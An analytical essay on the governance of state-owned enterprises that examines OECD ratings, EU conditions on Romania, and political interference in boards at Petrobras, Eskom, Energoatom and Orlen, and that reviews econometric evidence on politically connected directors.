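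The categories are broad. A country that follows good practice in 3 of its 60 state companies because those three are listed would be in Category 2, and so would one that follows it in a selected portfolio of 50 out of 60. The OECD also publishes an average category for each subject, which is harder to interpret because averaging gives the step from no practice to a bad one the same weight as the step from partial to full compliance.

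The exercise also left out several of the most important owners. The United States, Iceland, Japan and Mexico did not take part. The OECD covered the European Union, some other members and only three non-members (Brazil, the Philippines and Ukraine), so China, India and Saudi Arabia were absent too. Chinese state owners, who hold 86 of the 126 SOEs among the world's 500 largest companies, were therefore not rated. The ratings also give Luxembourg the same weight as Germany.

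### Governments as the source of the answers

Most of the evidence comes from governments. The OECD says its ratings draw on self-reported answers, which its staff supplemented with their own research and sometimes changed when they had evidence. Countries could also review and comment on the data about them.

The OECD's corrections to countries' answers can be large. Croatia, Greece, Iceland, Ireland and New Zealand all reported having an overarching ownership policy, but the OECD recorded that they had none, based on its separate data on market regulation. If it had accepted their answers, the share of countries with a policy would have been 63 percent instead of 53. A researcher can check whether a policy exists by asking for the document. It is harder to check whether a minister pressured a nomination committee, so errors on that kind of question are probably larger and harder to correct.

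The OECD tried to record what the law says and, "where possible", what happens in practice. Its table of board functions shows how difficult this is. The table lists France, Brazil, Romania and Thailand among the countries where boards choose the chief executive. But in France, Romania and Thailand the government often makes the appointment or has to approve it, and in Brazil line ministries propose the candidates.

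The table may also omit some countries where boards choose the chief executive. It does not list Spain as one, although the Spanish government reported that companies do not consult it on the choice. It also leaves out Greece, which reported the same for companies in its state-owned holding company. The table covers 42 jurisdictions, so each doubtful case changes the result by more than two percentage points. It is safer to say that boards choose the chief executive in between half and two thirds of countries than in exactly 60 percent.

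A country may also look worse simply because somebody has examined it closely. For several disclosure rules, the OECD noted that not all Romanian companies comply, and it made no such remark about any other country. Companies surely break disclosure rules elsewhere too, but the OECD had recently completed a full review of Romania's state companies and knew what to look for.

Changes in the sample also weaken comparisons over time. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2021) gave ownership models for 52 jurisdictions but board nomination practices for only 39. Between that edition and the next, the share of countries with dispersed ownership rose from 17 to 27 percent, an apparent retreat from the guidelines. The OECD attributes the rise partly to countries that stepped back from good practice and partly to the inclusion of new countries, but doesn't say how much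 each contributed.

The number rose from about nine countries (17 percent of 52) to 15 of 55 in 2024, an increase of about six, while the sample grew by only three on balance. New countries could explain the whole increase only if others had dropped out, so some of the retreat is probably real. Changes in the sample could also explain some of the rise in centralised and co-ordinated ownership from 41 to 53 percent.

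### Accession reviews and conditions on money

Governments that want to improve can learn a lot from each other. For example, Lithuania's Governance Coordination Centre (2026) sent two project managers to the Working Party's April meeting in Paris, where they discussed an OECD study of how states define and carry out their objectives for companies. The Centre expected the study to help identify possible improvements in Lithuania. This kind of pressure works on officials who already care about good ownership but has little effect on a minister who benefits from the existing arrangements.

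Candidates for OECD membership have a stronger incentive to follow the guidelines than existing members do. Eight countries joined between 2010 and 2021, after the first edition of the guidelines: Chile, Estonia, Israel, Slovenia, Latvia, Lithuania, Colombia and Costa Rica. On board nominations, the OECD put three of them in Category 1, five in Category 2 and none in Category 3. Seven of the 26 older members it rated were in Category 3. Countries that had to pass a review to join therefore seem to have done better than some of the older members.

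The evidence is only suggestive. If newer members were as likely as older ones to get a Category 3 rating, there would still be an 8 percent chance that none of the eight would get one. The pattern also does not hold for the minimum number of independent directors, where five of the eight newer members were in Category 3 or 4, compared with 13 of the 26 older ones. Accession reviews may have changed how countries choose directors more than whom they have to choose. Countries able to join the OECD may also have already been better at running appointments.

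The OECD loses most of its leverage over a country once that country joins. The Recommendation that contains the OECD's *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) requires the Working Party to report on implementation only every ten years after its 2029 report. A report due in several years would do little to deter a minister who wants to put a friend on a board next month.

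Some reformers hope that closer ties with the OECD will help even without membership. In a brief, the Malaysian think tank IDEAS (2026) presented co-operation between the OECD and ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional association, as an opportunity to strengthen reform of state companies. Indonesia and Thailand are already candidates for OECD membership, which gives them an incentive to reform. The OECD can offer Malaysia and Viet Nam advice and comparison, but it cannot threaten to withhold membership because they are not candidates.

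International lenders and the European Union can withhold money, and finance ministers respond to that faster than to a bad rating. But lenders and the EU need conditions they can verify. They can easily check that parliament has passed a law or that an agency has a president, but not whether the president was appointed on merit. A government under pressure therefore has a strong incentive to make the changes that outsiders can see.

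### Romania's two rounds of reform

Romania adopted its main rules for state companies in an emergency ordinance in 2011 and strengthened them in a law in 2016. According to the OECD's review of the country, the rules separated ownership from regulation by creating special units inside the line ministries, and gave the finance ministry a co-ordinating role. They also introduced transparent selection procedures for directors and executives, and a system for setting objectives and monitoring performance. The OECD called this "a strong legal framework".

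International financial institutions influenced both the ordinance and the law, and according to the OECD, implementation seems to have stalled once their reform projects ended. OECD (2023) describes "generally weak implementation" and advises Romania to strengthen the autonomy and independence of boards. Implementation can weaken without any change to the rules because the state habitually appoints "interim" executives. The law still requires a selection procedure, but a ministry can postpone it by extending the interim appointment.

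Romania then came under pressure again from the European Union. The EU's pandemic recovery fund, the Recovery and Resilience Facility, pays governments when they meet agreed milestones, and Romania's included better governance of state companies. Romania Insider's *Romania may reportedly lose Resilience Facility money for appointing politicized SOE managers* (2024) described a letter in which the European Commission found that Romania had not properly justified the appointments at five companies. The Commission was therefore checking actual appointments as well as the text of the law. Romania risked losing between €300 million and €500 million because it had not chosen top managers through transparent and competitive procedures.

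Romania also had to set up an agency, AMEPIP, to monitor the performance of state companies and help them find competent managers. The government appointed its first leaders in December 2023. They resigned in July 2024, after a Romanian news site reported concerns about conflicts of interest and insufficient qualifications, according to Romania Insider's *Romania sets up commissions to elect new leadership for SOE oversight agency*.

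Romania's government named new heads of AMEPIP, its agency for monitoring state companies, on 27 November 2025, one day before an extended deadline on which €330 million depended. Romania Insider's *Romania's government appoints heads of agency for monitoring state companies AMEPIP* (2025) noted that the two vice-presidents' past experience did not fit the agency's mission particularly well. A deadline of this kind gives a government more reason to fill the posts on time than to wait for better candidates.

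Appointing the managers of the companies themselves took longer. The Commission reportedly gave Romania until 31 March 2026 to appoint new managers at 48 companies, with €227 million at stake, according to Romania Insider's *EC reportedly gives Romania four-month extra time to appoint new managers*. Seven weeks before that date, ministries were still reporting on the launch of selection procedures in energy and transport companies, according to Lupășteanu (2026), in *Romanian government assesses progress on state-owned enterprise governance reform*. It is difficult to search properly for the heads of dozens of companies in seven weeks, especially if each search needs a profile, an advertisement, interviews and background checks.

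Romania Insider's *EC withholds EUR 459 mln under Romania's third Resilience Facility disbursement request* reported that the Commission released €351 million of the money it had suspended and withheld €459 million. The milestones at issue included the oversight agency and the governance of state companies. Even sums this large were not enough to make the government complete reforms it had originally promised for 2023.

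Romania's experience suggests that outside pressure has a fairly modest effect. The laws left by the lenders' projects stayed in force after the projects ended, and the EU could later demand that the government apply existing rules instead of starting again. But the pressure did not give ministers a lasting reason to give up control of appointments, and compliance slipped when nobody was checking. The OECD is cautious about the timing, and changes of government or a shortage of skilled officials may also have contributed to the stall. Still, its 2026 review of Ukraine found a similar gap between a new law and its enforcement, which the OECD acknowledged when it praised the country's progress.

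The EU will soon have less money to withhold from Romania. On 30 November 2026 the Commission partially approved the country's final payment request, worth €6 billion, according to ACTMedia's *European Commission partially approves Romania's PNRR final payment request* (2026). The Commission found that Romania had met 34 of 40 milestones and 47 of 64 targets, with shortfalls in public administration and governance, among other areas. Romania is still a candidate for OECD membership, so until it joins, its ministers have at least one outside reason to run the selection procedures properly.

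## How the rules held under political pressure in Brazil, South Africa, Ukraine and Poland

Romania's ministries mostly resisted reform by delaying it. Politicians in Brazil, South Africa, Ukraine and Poland tested the rules for state companies more directly, by challenging them in court, packing a board, dismissing a board, or replacing many boards after an election. Scandals and changes of government drew attention to these countries, so they are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often they fail.

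### Brazil's waiting period and the chief executives of Petrobras

Brazil's Congress passed the State Companies Law, Law 13.303, in June 2016, during the Operation Car Wash investigation. Prosecutors had found that politicians put allies into senior jobs at Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, where they took bribes from contractors and passed part of the money to parties. Article 17 of the law bars ministers, state and municipal secretaries and senior political appointees from the boards and executive posts of state companies. It also makes people who have helped to run a party or organise an election campaign wait 36 months before taking these posts, which covers campaign strategists whom the OECD's definition of independence can miss.

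After Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the presidency in October 2022, the waiting period barred people who had organised his campaign from these posts until late 2025. In December 2022 the lower house voted to cut the wait to 30 days, but the Senate had not agreed by the time the Supreme Court ruled on the law. The Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB), an ally of Lula, had asked the court to strike down both restrictions, arguing that they violated equality, access to public office and the freedom to take part in politics.

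Ricardo Lewandowski, the judge in charge of the case, suspended the rules on his own by issuing an injunction on 16 March 2023, according to the case record in Diário Oficial da União (2024), Brazil's official gazette. His vote on the merits would have let ministers serve on boards and barred party and campaign figures only while they were still active in those roles, so a campaign manager could have joined a board days after leaving the campaign. The injunction stayed in force while two other judges, one after the other, took more time to study the case.

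On 9 May 2024 the court upheld both restrictions by seven votes to four. One of the four dissenters, Kassio Nunes Marques, accepted the ban on ministers but would have shortened the waiting period to 21 months. The majority cited the OECD's separate guidelines on corruption and integrity in state companies, along with work by the G20 and the World Bank, as evidence that these companies are unusually vulnerable to misuse of funds. Non-binding guidelines can therefore help a court decide whether a restriction is reasonable. But the court also deferred to the legislature, and would probably have upheld a 30-day wait on the same grounds if Congress had passed one.

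The judges unanimously allowed everyone whom governments had appointed under the injunction to keep their jobs. They reasoned that these appointments had been lawful at the time and that abrupt changes would disrupt the companies' plans. This is understandable, but it means that the government benefited from the delay even though it lost the case. The injunction lasted 420 days, or 29 percent of a four-year presidential term.

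Law 13.303 did less to protect the managers of Petrobras, because it restricts who may be appointed to a state company but does not limit the state's reasons for dismissing them. The federal government holds just over half of Petrobras's voting shares, so it can elect most of the directors, and the board chooses the chief executive from its members. Between February 2021 and June 2022, President Jair Bolsonaro forced out three chief executives after disputes over rising fuel prices. In August 2022 the government also used its votes to elect two directors whom the Petrobras board had judged ineligible because of conflicts of interest.

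On 14 May 2024, five days after the Supreme Court confirmed one of the strictest eligibility rules in any large state sector, Lula removed Jean Paul Prates as head of Petrobras. Lula had chosen Prates, a former senator from his own party, at the start of his term, but they had disagreed over dividends and the pace of investment. The eligibility rule did not prevent the removal.

The government found it easier to replace Petrobras's chief executives than to change its fuel prices. Petrobras had linked its prices to the cost of imports since 2016, and its articles of association require the state to compensate the company for serving a public purpose on worse than market terms. In June 2022 José Mauro Coelho, the last of the three chief executives Bolsonaro forced out, raised the price of diesel by 14 percent, although the government had named his successor weeks earlier. Directors who approved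 sales at a loss could expect lawsuits from private shareholders, which may have worried them more than the president's anger. Petrobras did not abandon the strict link to import costs until May 2023, under Prates.

The court's ruling leaves the waiting period in place for the presidential term that begins in January 2027, so people who organised a campaign in 2026 will have to wait until about October 2029. The next president can still use the state's votes to replace the head of Petrobras within weeks. The OECD put Brazil in Category 3 for board nominations, below New Zealand, which allows political officials on boards and has no comparable waiting period. The rating makes more sense considering how Brazilian governments use their votes as well as what the law prohibits.

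### South Africa: captured boards and an abandoned holding company

At Eskom and Transnet, South Africa's state power and freight transport companies, a minister chose the directors with the cabinet's approval, and no independent body had to agree. A judicial commission chaired by Raymond Zondo spent about four years investigating abuses of such powers as part of "state capture", the South African term for private interests gaining control of public decisions through allies in office. In its reports on Transnet (February 2022) and Eskom (April 2022), the commission traced much of the damage at the two companies back to appointments.

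In 2009, Transnet's board and the responsible minister, Barbara Hogan, resisted President Jacob Zuma's preferred candidate for chief executive. The post stayed vacant, and Zuma dismissed Hogan in late 2010. Her successor changed the board within weeks, and Brian Molefe became chief executive in February 2011. The commission linked about R41 billion of Transnet's contracts to state capture, much of it for locomotives. That was nearly three quarters of the total it identified across the state.

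In December 2014 another minister replaced most of Eskom's board. On 11 March 2015 the new board suspended four senior executives, including the chief executive. The commission found that people outside the company had planned the suspensions, and that Eskom's chair had heard about the plan three days earlier at a meeting in the president's Durban residence. In April 2015 Molefe moved from Transnet to run Eskom. In 2016 Eskom paid a company owned by the Gupta family, who were close to Zuma, about R660 million in advance for coal. The company was raising the money to buy a coal mine at the time.

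The Eskom case is awkward for the arm's-length model because the board itself suspended the executives. Eskom would have passed a check of whether its board had authority over management. More autonomy helps when board members are loyal to the company, but it also protects members who are loyal to someone else from the officials and legislators who might have stopped them.

The checks that worked came from outside the companies, but they were slow. Journalists published leaked emails. The Public Protector, an independent ombudsman, called for a judicial inquiry in 2016, and a court ordered Zuma to set one up. The commission published its findings on Eskom seven years after the suspensions, by which time the company had long been imposing rolling blackouts because it could not generate enough power.

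#### Two sets of appointment guidelines

The commission recommended that a standing body, independent of ministers, find and vet candidates for boards and senior executive posts. The government had already promised better procedures. *Draft policy to strengthen SOE governance* (2017), from the government news agency SAnews, reported that Cyril Ramaphosa, then deputy president, listed a guide for appointing directors and chief executives among the reforms the government had adopted. He said that appointments "must follow a well-planned, formal and transparent procedure". In Parliament of South Africa's *Unrevised Hansard* (2026), the planning minister told members in May 2026 that her department had developed a standardised national guideline for appointing boards and chief executives. The new guideline suggests that the 2017 guide had not worked.

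The commission thought the most important feature was a separate body with some power over the list of candidates, and a guide that ministers write for themselves does not provide one.

#### The National State Enterprises Bill

The government put more effort into reorganising ownership. South Africa's *National State Enterprises Bill* (2024) would have moved the state's shares in national companies into a holding company owned solely by the state. Pravin Gordhan, the minister behind it, said the model would separate ownership from policy and regulation and "minimise the scope for political interference", according to BusinessTech's *Big changes for state-owned companies in South Africa*. The case for change was strong. The same article reports that the government had put R282.5 billion into state companies since 2019 and received R1 million in dividends.

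Before the Bill passed, the government abolished the ministry that had owned the main companies. Creamer Media's *SOEs to report to line departments* (2024) explained that this ministry acted as shareholder partly to reduce conflicts of interest in the departments that made policy. In August 2024 President Ramaphosa gave the shareholder's powers to line ministers. According to Politicsweb's *Responsibilities assigned for certain SOE's to ministers* (2024), Eskom went to the minister of electricity and energy, and the arms maker Denel went to the minister of defence. Both ministers then held roles that Guideline III.A says a state should separate, and the defence ministry was also an obvious customer for Denel's weapons.

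Parliament might have ended this arrangement by passing the Bill, but many members feared that the holding company would be worse. In July 2025 the National Treasury told the responsible committee that centralisation could increase political interference and the risk of state capture (Parliament of South Africa, 2025). It also objected that the Bill would exempt the holding company and its subsidiaries from the Public Finance Management Act, the main law on how public bodies handle money. The committee questioned the R615 million cost of setting up the company, and most members wanted to pause.

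South Africans had good reason to worry about concentrating power, since a captured holding company could have appointed the boards of both Eskom and Transnet. But dispersed ownership had not protected the country either, because a single ministry oversaw both companies during the years of capture and one president chose every minister who led it. The Bill's exemption from financial controls was a better reason to object, since it would have removed one of the few checks that did not depend on the president.

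The Bill was still on Parliament's list of pending legislation on 31 July 2026 (Parliament of South Africa, 2026), but by October the government had abandoned it. Polity's *South Africa to establish new Commission to oversee State firms* (2026) reported that the government had shelved the holding company and would create a commission, chaired by Ramaphosa, to co-ordinate the companies' work and review a national strategy for them. Africa Intelligence's *Ramaphosa moves to retake control over loss-making public firms* (2026) described this as tightening the president's control. The commission was still a plan on 25 November, according to Mahlaka's *Ramaphosa takes another stab at fixing SOEs* (2026).

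Presidential bodies of this kind are not new in South Africa. In 2016 Zuma told parliament that his own council for state companies would "coordinate and supervise" without taking over the work of departments, according to SAnews' *New Presidential Council to ensure improved SOC oversight* (2016). A committee led by Ramaphosa had proposed that council. The Zondo Commission later described Zuma's interference in Transnet and Eskom, so a body that depends on the president's good intentions would have been little help when the country most needed one.

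The Institute of Directors in South Africa made a similar point about the Bill's reported withdrawal. According to *Changing structures will not fix governance without changing behaviour* (Gibson, 2026), the institute's chief executive, Parmi Natesan, argued that no ministry, holding company or commission would solve the problem without better appointments and less interference. Natesan also objected to governments repeatedly replacing boards. The institute represents directors and has an interest in their independence, but Eskom's history supports its argument.

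Some dealings between the government and Eskom have become more orderly. On 27 August 2026 Ramaphosa met Eskom's chair and reaffirmed the government's commitment to an independent transmission operator that would own the power grid (South African Government, *President Cyril Ramaphosa asserts commitment to energy reform*, 2026). An owner can properly decide whether to split a state company, and the president dealt with the chair and published the outcome. Guideline II.C recommends roughly this approach, which is very different from the 2015 meeting in Durban.

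### Ukraine's independent boards and the Energoatom case

Foreign lenders and governments persuaded Ukraine to put independent directors on the supervisory boards of its large state energy companies and to let those boards choose the chief executives. The cabinet kept the shareholder's power to appoint and dismiss the boards. It used this power at Naftogaz, the state gas company, on 28 April 2021, when it judged the board's work unsatisfactory, suspended the board for two days and used the suspension to replace the chief executive.

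In September 2024, political pressure on Ukrenergo, the grid operator, seemed to come through its board, which dismissed the chief executive. Two independent directors resigned, calling the decision politically motivated. In both companies, the rule that the board chooses the chief executive formally remained in place.

On 10 November 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Bureau of Ukraine (NABU) announced Operation Midas, an investigation into Energoatom, which runs the country's nuclear power stations. Investigators alleged that a criminal group had made the company's suppliers pay kickbacks, which Nuclear Engineering International put at 10 to 15 percent of contract value. Suppliers who refused risked losing their approved status or waiting indefinitely for payment. OSW's *Operation Midas* (2025), an analysis by a Warsaw research institute, estimated that the group took at least $100 million.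 At those rates, $100 million in kickbacks would correspond to contracts worth about $670 million to $1 billion.

#### What the board knew and did

The suspects listed in Zavadska's *The government prematurely dissolved the Supervisory Board of “Energoatom”* include a former adviser to the energy minister and Energoatom's executive director for physical protection and security, but no member of the supervisory board. It is unclear whether the board knew about the scheme before NABU announced it. Kickbacks are hard to spot in a company's accounts because the contract looks normal and the supplier pays the bribe out of its own money. The threat to withhold payment may have left better evidence. If some suppliers regularly waited months for their money while others did not, an internal auditor could have asked why.

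On 11 November, the board promised a special meeting, an independent review of the transactions and an evaluation of internal controls in a statement published by Energoatom (2025). One member, the former economy minister Tymofiy Mylovanov, resigned that day. He said he had proposed suspending the officials under investigation and creating an independent ethics and compliance committee, but that his proposals had not won support. According to Zavadska, he also called the board's decisions formal and its process too bureaucratic. His account may be somewhat self-serving, since he was leaving a discredited board, but the board's statement did not mention any suspensions.

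The cabinet dismissed the board the same day. According to NV's *Cabinet dissolves Energoatom’s oversight board* (2025), Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko argued that the board had "full authority, from appointing management to controlling the company's activities", that the government had not interfered, and that the board had to answer for the result. A cabinet order formally judged the board's work unsatisfactory, according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers recognized the work of the supervisory board*.

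Svyrydenko was right that a board that accepts authority over management should lose its place if it misses fraud on this scale. But the cabinet reached its verdict one day after the case became public, and only then ordered a state audit. The claim that the government had not interfered was also too convenient. According to Zavadska, the man who was energy minister during part of the alleged scheme appeared on NABU's recordings, and investigators searched his home or office. If the allegations are true, people with political connections did not need to give the board orders because they could control payments without it.

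NABU and the specialised prosecutors who work with it were the safeguard that worked. They gathered nearly a thousand hours of recordings, according to OSW, and acted against people close to the government. A few months earlier, in July 2025, parliament had threatened their independence by putting both agencies under the control of the prosecutor general, who answers to the president. It reversed the decision nine days later after street protests and pressure from the European Union.

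#### A new board without pay or insurance

Ukrinform's *Government terminates powers of Energoatom's supervisory board* reported that the economy ministry had one week to propose a new board in consultation with international partners. The cabinet approved four independent members in January 2026, and the board took office in February, so Energoatom ran nuclear plants in wartime for about three months without a supervisory board. Dismissing a whole board at once can leave such a gap, even when the reason is good. Codelco's staggered terms make one much less likely.

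The new board has been more active. Its first personnel decision was to remove the executive whom the company had suspended over Operation Midas, according to Energoatom (2026). It set up four committees, each chaired by an independent member, and ordered an assessment that could reach back to the start of 2022. On 8 May NABU sent the board information about possible crimes by other officials. The board met two days later and had several employees suspended from the following morning. In another notice of suspicion, NABU accused the company's former security director of laundering more than UAH 30 million between 2023 and 2025 (NABU, *Operation Midas*).

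In May 2026 the board was still choosing people to lead internal audit, compliance and risk management, and had only just approved an independent system for whistleblowers. The previous board was probably trying to supervise a company of more than 30,000 people without some of the usual means of finding out what was happening in it. The guidelines ask for these functions, but they get less attention than board appointments, perhaps because vacancies in them don't lead people to resign in protest.

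The government also weakened the new board more quietly, whether or not it meant to. By May the independent members had worked for three months without the pay or liability insurance that their contracts promised. This insurance covers directors' legal costs if someone sues them over a decision, so a director who suspends a powerful manager without it risks paying for the consequences personally. The board complained that these conditions "compromise the independence" that the law required of it. In June Ekonomichna Pravda's *"Енергоатом" шукає керівника, поки його наглядова рада втрачає склад* reported that the board was losing members while it searched for a chief executive. The cabinet appointed two new independent members in July, according to Delo.ua's *Кабмін оновив склад наглядової ради "Енергоатому"*.

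The board nevertheless finished the search. In May it had authorised an international recruitment firm and separated the job of chief executive from that of chief nuclear officer, so candidates no longer needed a nuclear licence. In August a new prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, urged the board to form Energoatom's management "as soon as possible", according to Radio Svoboda's *Корецький закликав «якнайшвидше» сформувати керівництво «Енергоатому»*. The board chose Yuriy Tkachuk in September, after a competition that the Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine described as independent in *Наглядова рада Енергоатома визначила переможців конкурсів на посади генерального директора*. Four months is a credible length for such a search, compared with the six days that Codelco's new board took. A public assessment of Energoatom's governance against OECD and other standards is due by the end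 of 2026.

### Poland's full marks and its replaced boards

Under a 2016 Polish act on managing state property, the state's candidates for the supervisory boards of state companies need a degree and several years' work experience. They must also have passed a special exam or hold a recognised qualification, such as an MBA. They may not hold party office or work for a member of parliament. A council appointed by the prime minister gives an opinion on each candidate. The OECD gave Poland the top rating for board nominations, but put it in Category 3 for its minimum number of independent directors and its definition of companies' objectives.

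The conditions did not stop governments from filling boards with their supporters. Law and Justice won Poland's 2015 election, and within two months of the party taking office, one of its former ministers was running Orlen, the country's largest fuel company. A former mayor with links to the party took over in 2018 and was still in charge when the OECD collected its data. Poland therefore received the OECD's top rating while a political ally of the government ran its best-known state-controlled company.

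The opposition fought the 2023 election partly on this issue. Civic Coalition, its largest party, promised to dismiss everyone on the supervisory and management boards of state companies and recruit replacements through open competitions. The promise was popular, but it meant replacing every board because of an election, which the annotation to Guideline II.C advises against. The new government took office on 13 December 2023. Orlen's chief executive left in early February 2024, and on 6 February a shareholders' meeting replaced the supervisory board. The state held just under half of Orlen's shares, which is usually enough to win a vote at such a meeting. Other large state-controlled companies, including the insurer PZU and several power producers, also got new boards that winter.

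If its predecessor had appointed directors for their loyalty, the new government had a case for replacing them. Keeping them would have rewarded the earlier breach, and hostile boards could have obstructed the government for years. But the next government can make the same case, so each side has a reason to replace the other's directors and little reason to be the first to keep them. Directors who expect to lose their seats after the next election also have little reason to think about the company's position in ten years.

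Polish company law makes it easy to replace boards after an election, because shareholders can remove supervisory directors before their terms end without proving wrongdoing. The OECD's rating for nominations does not capture this problem. Suppose two countries choose directors through the same careful process, but the first keeps them for six years and the second replaces the whole board after every election with equally qualified supporters of the winner. Both could receive full marks for nominations, although only the first country's boards can safely refuse a minister.

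The qualifications have also proved easy to obtain. Since 2024 prosecutors have been pursuing a case about Collegium Humanum, a private university in Warsaw that they suspect of selling diplomas. Politicians and officials had used its MBAs to qualify for board seats. When a law accepts a particular certificate as proof of competence, people who want board seats have a reason to buy that certificate.

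Both governments followed the formal steps. They called shareholders' meetings, gave notice and put forward candidates who met the conditions on paper, and private shareholders in the listed companies could see who was joining the board. These steps kept out some plainly unqualified people but did not slow the turnover much. If power changes hands at Poland's next parliamentary election, due in 2027, and the law on removing directors stays as it is, another round of replacements is likely.

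### Which safeguards failed first

The table shows the first important safeguard to fail in each case and the one that lasted best. It lists Naftogaz and Energoatom separately for Ukraine because their failures were different.

| Case | First to fail | Most durable |
|---|---|---|
| Petrobras, Brazil | Security of the chief executive's job | The eligibility rules, after a suspension of nearly 14 months |
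| Eskom and Transnet, South Africa | Impartial choice of directors | Courts, the Public Protector and the press |
| Naftogaz, Ukraine | Security of the board's tenure | The formal rule that the board chooses the chief executive |
| Energoatom, Ukraine | Internal controls | The anti-corruption agencies |
| Orlen and other companies, Poland | Security of the board's tenure | Formal qualifications and meeting procedures |

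Job security failed first in three of the five cases, probably because dismissal takes the least effort. A government that wants to change who is eligible has to persuade a legislature or a court, but one that wants to remove a director usually only has to vote its shares, as any large owner may. Lula's allies needed an injunction to suspend the waiting period, while Lula could replace the head of Petrobras without changing the law.

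The more durable safeguards mostly depended on people the responsible minister could not dismiss, such as judges, anti-corruption investigators and private shareholders with a right to sue. But these people tended to act after the damage was done. Brazil's Supreme Court took more than a year to restore the waiting period, and the Zondo Commission could not undo the damage it described at Eskom.

A government could strengthen the rules at their weakest point, dismissal, by making directors harder to remove. It could, for instance, require a court's agreement, as Chile does for Codelco's shortlisted directors. The best argument against making removal too hard is Energoatom, whose old board may well have deserved dismissal. A long court case would have left that board in charge of a nuclear operator during a criminal investigation. As a compromise, the law could let the state suspend directors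 at once for a short, fixed period, with published reasons, and let a court decide whether they return. It should also stop the government from replacing the chief executive while the board is suspended, which is what Ukraine's government did during the two-day suspension at Naftogaz.

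## Whether politically insulated boards run companies better

The cases in Brazil, South Africa, Ukraine and Poland show how governments get around the rules, but not whether companies do better when governments follow them. Economists have tried to find out by comparing large numbers of companies. Most economists count the politicians on a board or look up the chief executive's past jobs, because those facts are public. They can rarely observe whether a minister gives private instructions or could easily dismiss the directors. In most of this research, a board of engineers would therefore look well insulated even if they all expected to lose their seats for refusing a minister.

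### Politicians in Italian utilities and officials in Chinese companies

Menozzi, Gutiérrez Urtiaga and Vannoni (2011), in *Board Composition, Political Connections and Performance in State-Owned Enterprises*, studied data from 1994 to 2004 on 114 Italian gas, water and electricity utilities. They traced the backgrounds of 1,630 directors and counted directors as politically connected if they had held a seat in national, regional or local government, belonged to a party or had well-known ties to one. By this broad definition, about nine in ten board members were connected.

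Each additional politically connected director was associated with about 1.9 percent more employees in the same year, which is nine or ten jobs at a utility with 500 workers. Return on investment (operating profit as a share of the capital invested) was also 0.4 percentage points lower for each such director, compared with an average of 6.9 percent. The profit result is significant only at the 10 percent level, so a difference at least this large could appear by chance up to one time in ten even if these directors had no effect on profit.

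The employment result may reflect board size rather than political connections. Almost every director was connected, so boards with more connected directors were nearly always bigger. When Menozzi and colleagues included board size and the share of connected directors separately, bigger boards still went with higher employment, but the share had no significant effect. For profit, board size no longer mattered, but a utility whose directors were all connected earned a return four to five points lower than a similar utility where only half were.

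Independent directors had no significant effect on employment or profit. Menozzi and colleagues suspected that some were independent in name only, because they found directors labelled independent who had political ties to the main shareholder. The lack of a significant effect raises doubts about the OECD's reliance on independent directors, but the finding about political ties supports the stricter definition of independence it adopted in 2024.

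In *Politically connected CEOs, corporate governance, and Post-IPO performance*, Fan, Wong and Zhang (2007) examined 790 Chinese companies that first sold shares to the public between 1993 and 2001. The state usually kept control. In 27 percent of the companies, the chief executive was a current or former government official or military officer. Over the three years after listing, these companies' shares did 18 percentage points worse, relative to the market, than the other companies' shares. The gap was still 15 points after the researchers adjusted for size, debt, industry and other differences. Sales growth was also about 21 points lower.

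Fan and colleagues' results are evidence against putting officials in charge of companies, but they do not test whether a board would have chosen better than the government. The Chinese government had the right to appoint the chief executive of any listed company, including those whose chief executive had never been an official. The study therefore compared two kinds of people whom the state was willing to accept.

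### Why connected directors may only appear to do harm

Suppose a water company with old, leaking pipes earns 2 percent on its capital whoever runs it, and another with new pipes earns 8 percent. The mayor appoints a well-connected politician to the first company's board because the company needs grants from the regional government. A researcher who compares the two companies will conclude that the politician lowered the return by six percentage points, even though he did no harm. If politicians instead prefer seats at rich companies, a simple comparison will understate the damage they do.

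Fan and colleagues worried that Chinese provinces with high unemployment or weak budgets had more reason to put officials in charge of companies. They split their sample in half four ways: by the province's income, its budget deficit, its unemployment rate and the company's profitability before listing. Companies run by officials did worse in all eight halves, by 13 to 22 points, which makes local poverty an unlikely explanation. But a government may know about a company's problems long before they appear in published figures, and splitting the sample cannot correct for that.

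To isolate the effect of the current board, Menozzi and colleagues used a method that removes permanent differences between companies. It relies on past values of variables such as board membership, because an event this year cannot have influenced earlier appointments. The method fails if problems develop slowly. If a mayor appointed politicians three years ago because the pipes were already getting worse, those appointments are also linked to today's losses. The employment analysis used more past values than there were companies, which makes the standard test of their validity unlikely to detect a problem.

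Comparisons between countries are harder still. Norway lets boards choose chief executives, but it also has honest courts, a free press and well-trained officials, any of which could explain why its state companies do well. Political goals matter too. Esade's *The impact of political ideology on state-owned enterprises performance* describes research by Ruth Aguilera, who found better financial results in state companies under right-leaning governments. If such a government replaced the politicians on boards in the same year that it told companies to earn more, the new directors might get credit for gains that came from the new instructions.

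A better test needs a rule that applies to some companies and not to others, for reasons unrelated to how well they perform. Italy and Brazil have both adopted rules that come close to meeting this condition.

### Two Italian laws that changed boards

A 2011 Italian law set a minimum share of women on the boards of state companies. A second law, in 2012, barred people who had recently held local political office nearby from executive posts in them. Both laws covered companies in which public bodies owned a majority of the shares, but not those in which they owned a minority. Baltrunaite, Cannella and colleagues (2021), in *Board composition and performance of state-owned enterprises*, compared about 3,500 of the majority-owned companies with 3,100 of the minority-owned ones between 2008 and 2018. The final version, published in a journal in 2025, has the same main findings.

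Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. If profits rose by three points in the majority-owned companies and by two points in the others, the estimated effect of the laws is one point. Permanent differences between the two groups don't affect this estimate, but the method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the laws. That assumption is plausible here because the make-up of the two groups' boards had followed the same trend in the years before the laws.

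The share of politicians on the affected boards fell by about 2 percentage points, and the share of women rose by 4. Profit rose by about 1 percent of assets and debt fell slightly, while revenue per worker did not change significantly. The researchers also estimated each director's talent from how productive companies were when that person served on their boards, and found that average talent rose by about 5 percent. Most of the improvement came from better new directors, both men and women, and a smaller part from the departure of weaker men.

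This study gives the most convincing evidence of cause and effect, but it cannot separate the effects of the two laws. If the fall in politicians explained the whole gain in profit, removing all the politicians, who held about a third of the seats, would raise profit by some 16 percent of assets, which is hard to believe. The estimate by Menozzi and colleagues implies that 2 percent fewer politicians would add only about 0.2 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure profit differently, but it suggests that most of the gain came from the women's quota and the wider search for directors.

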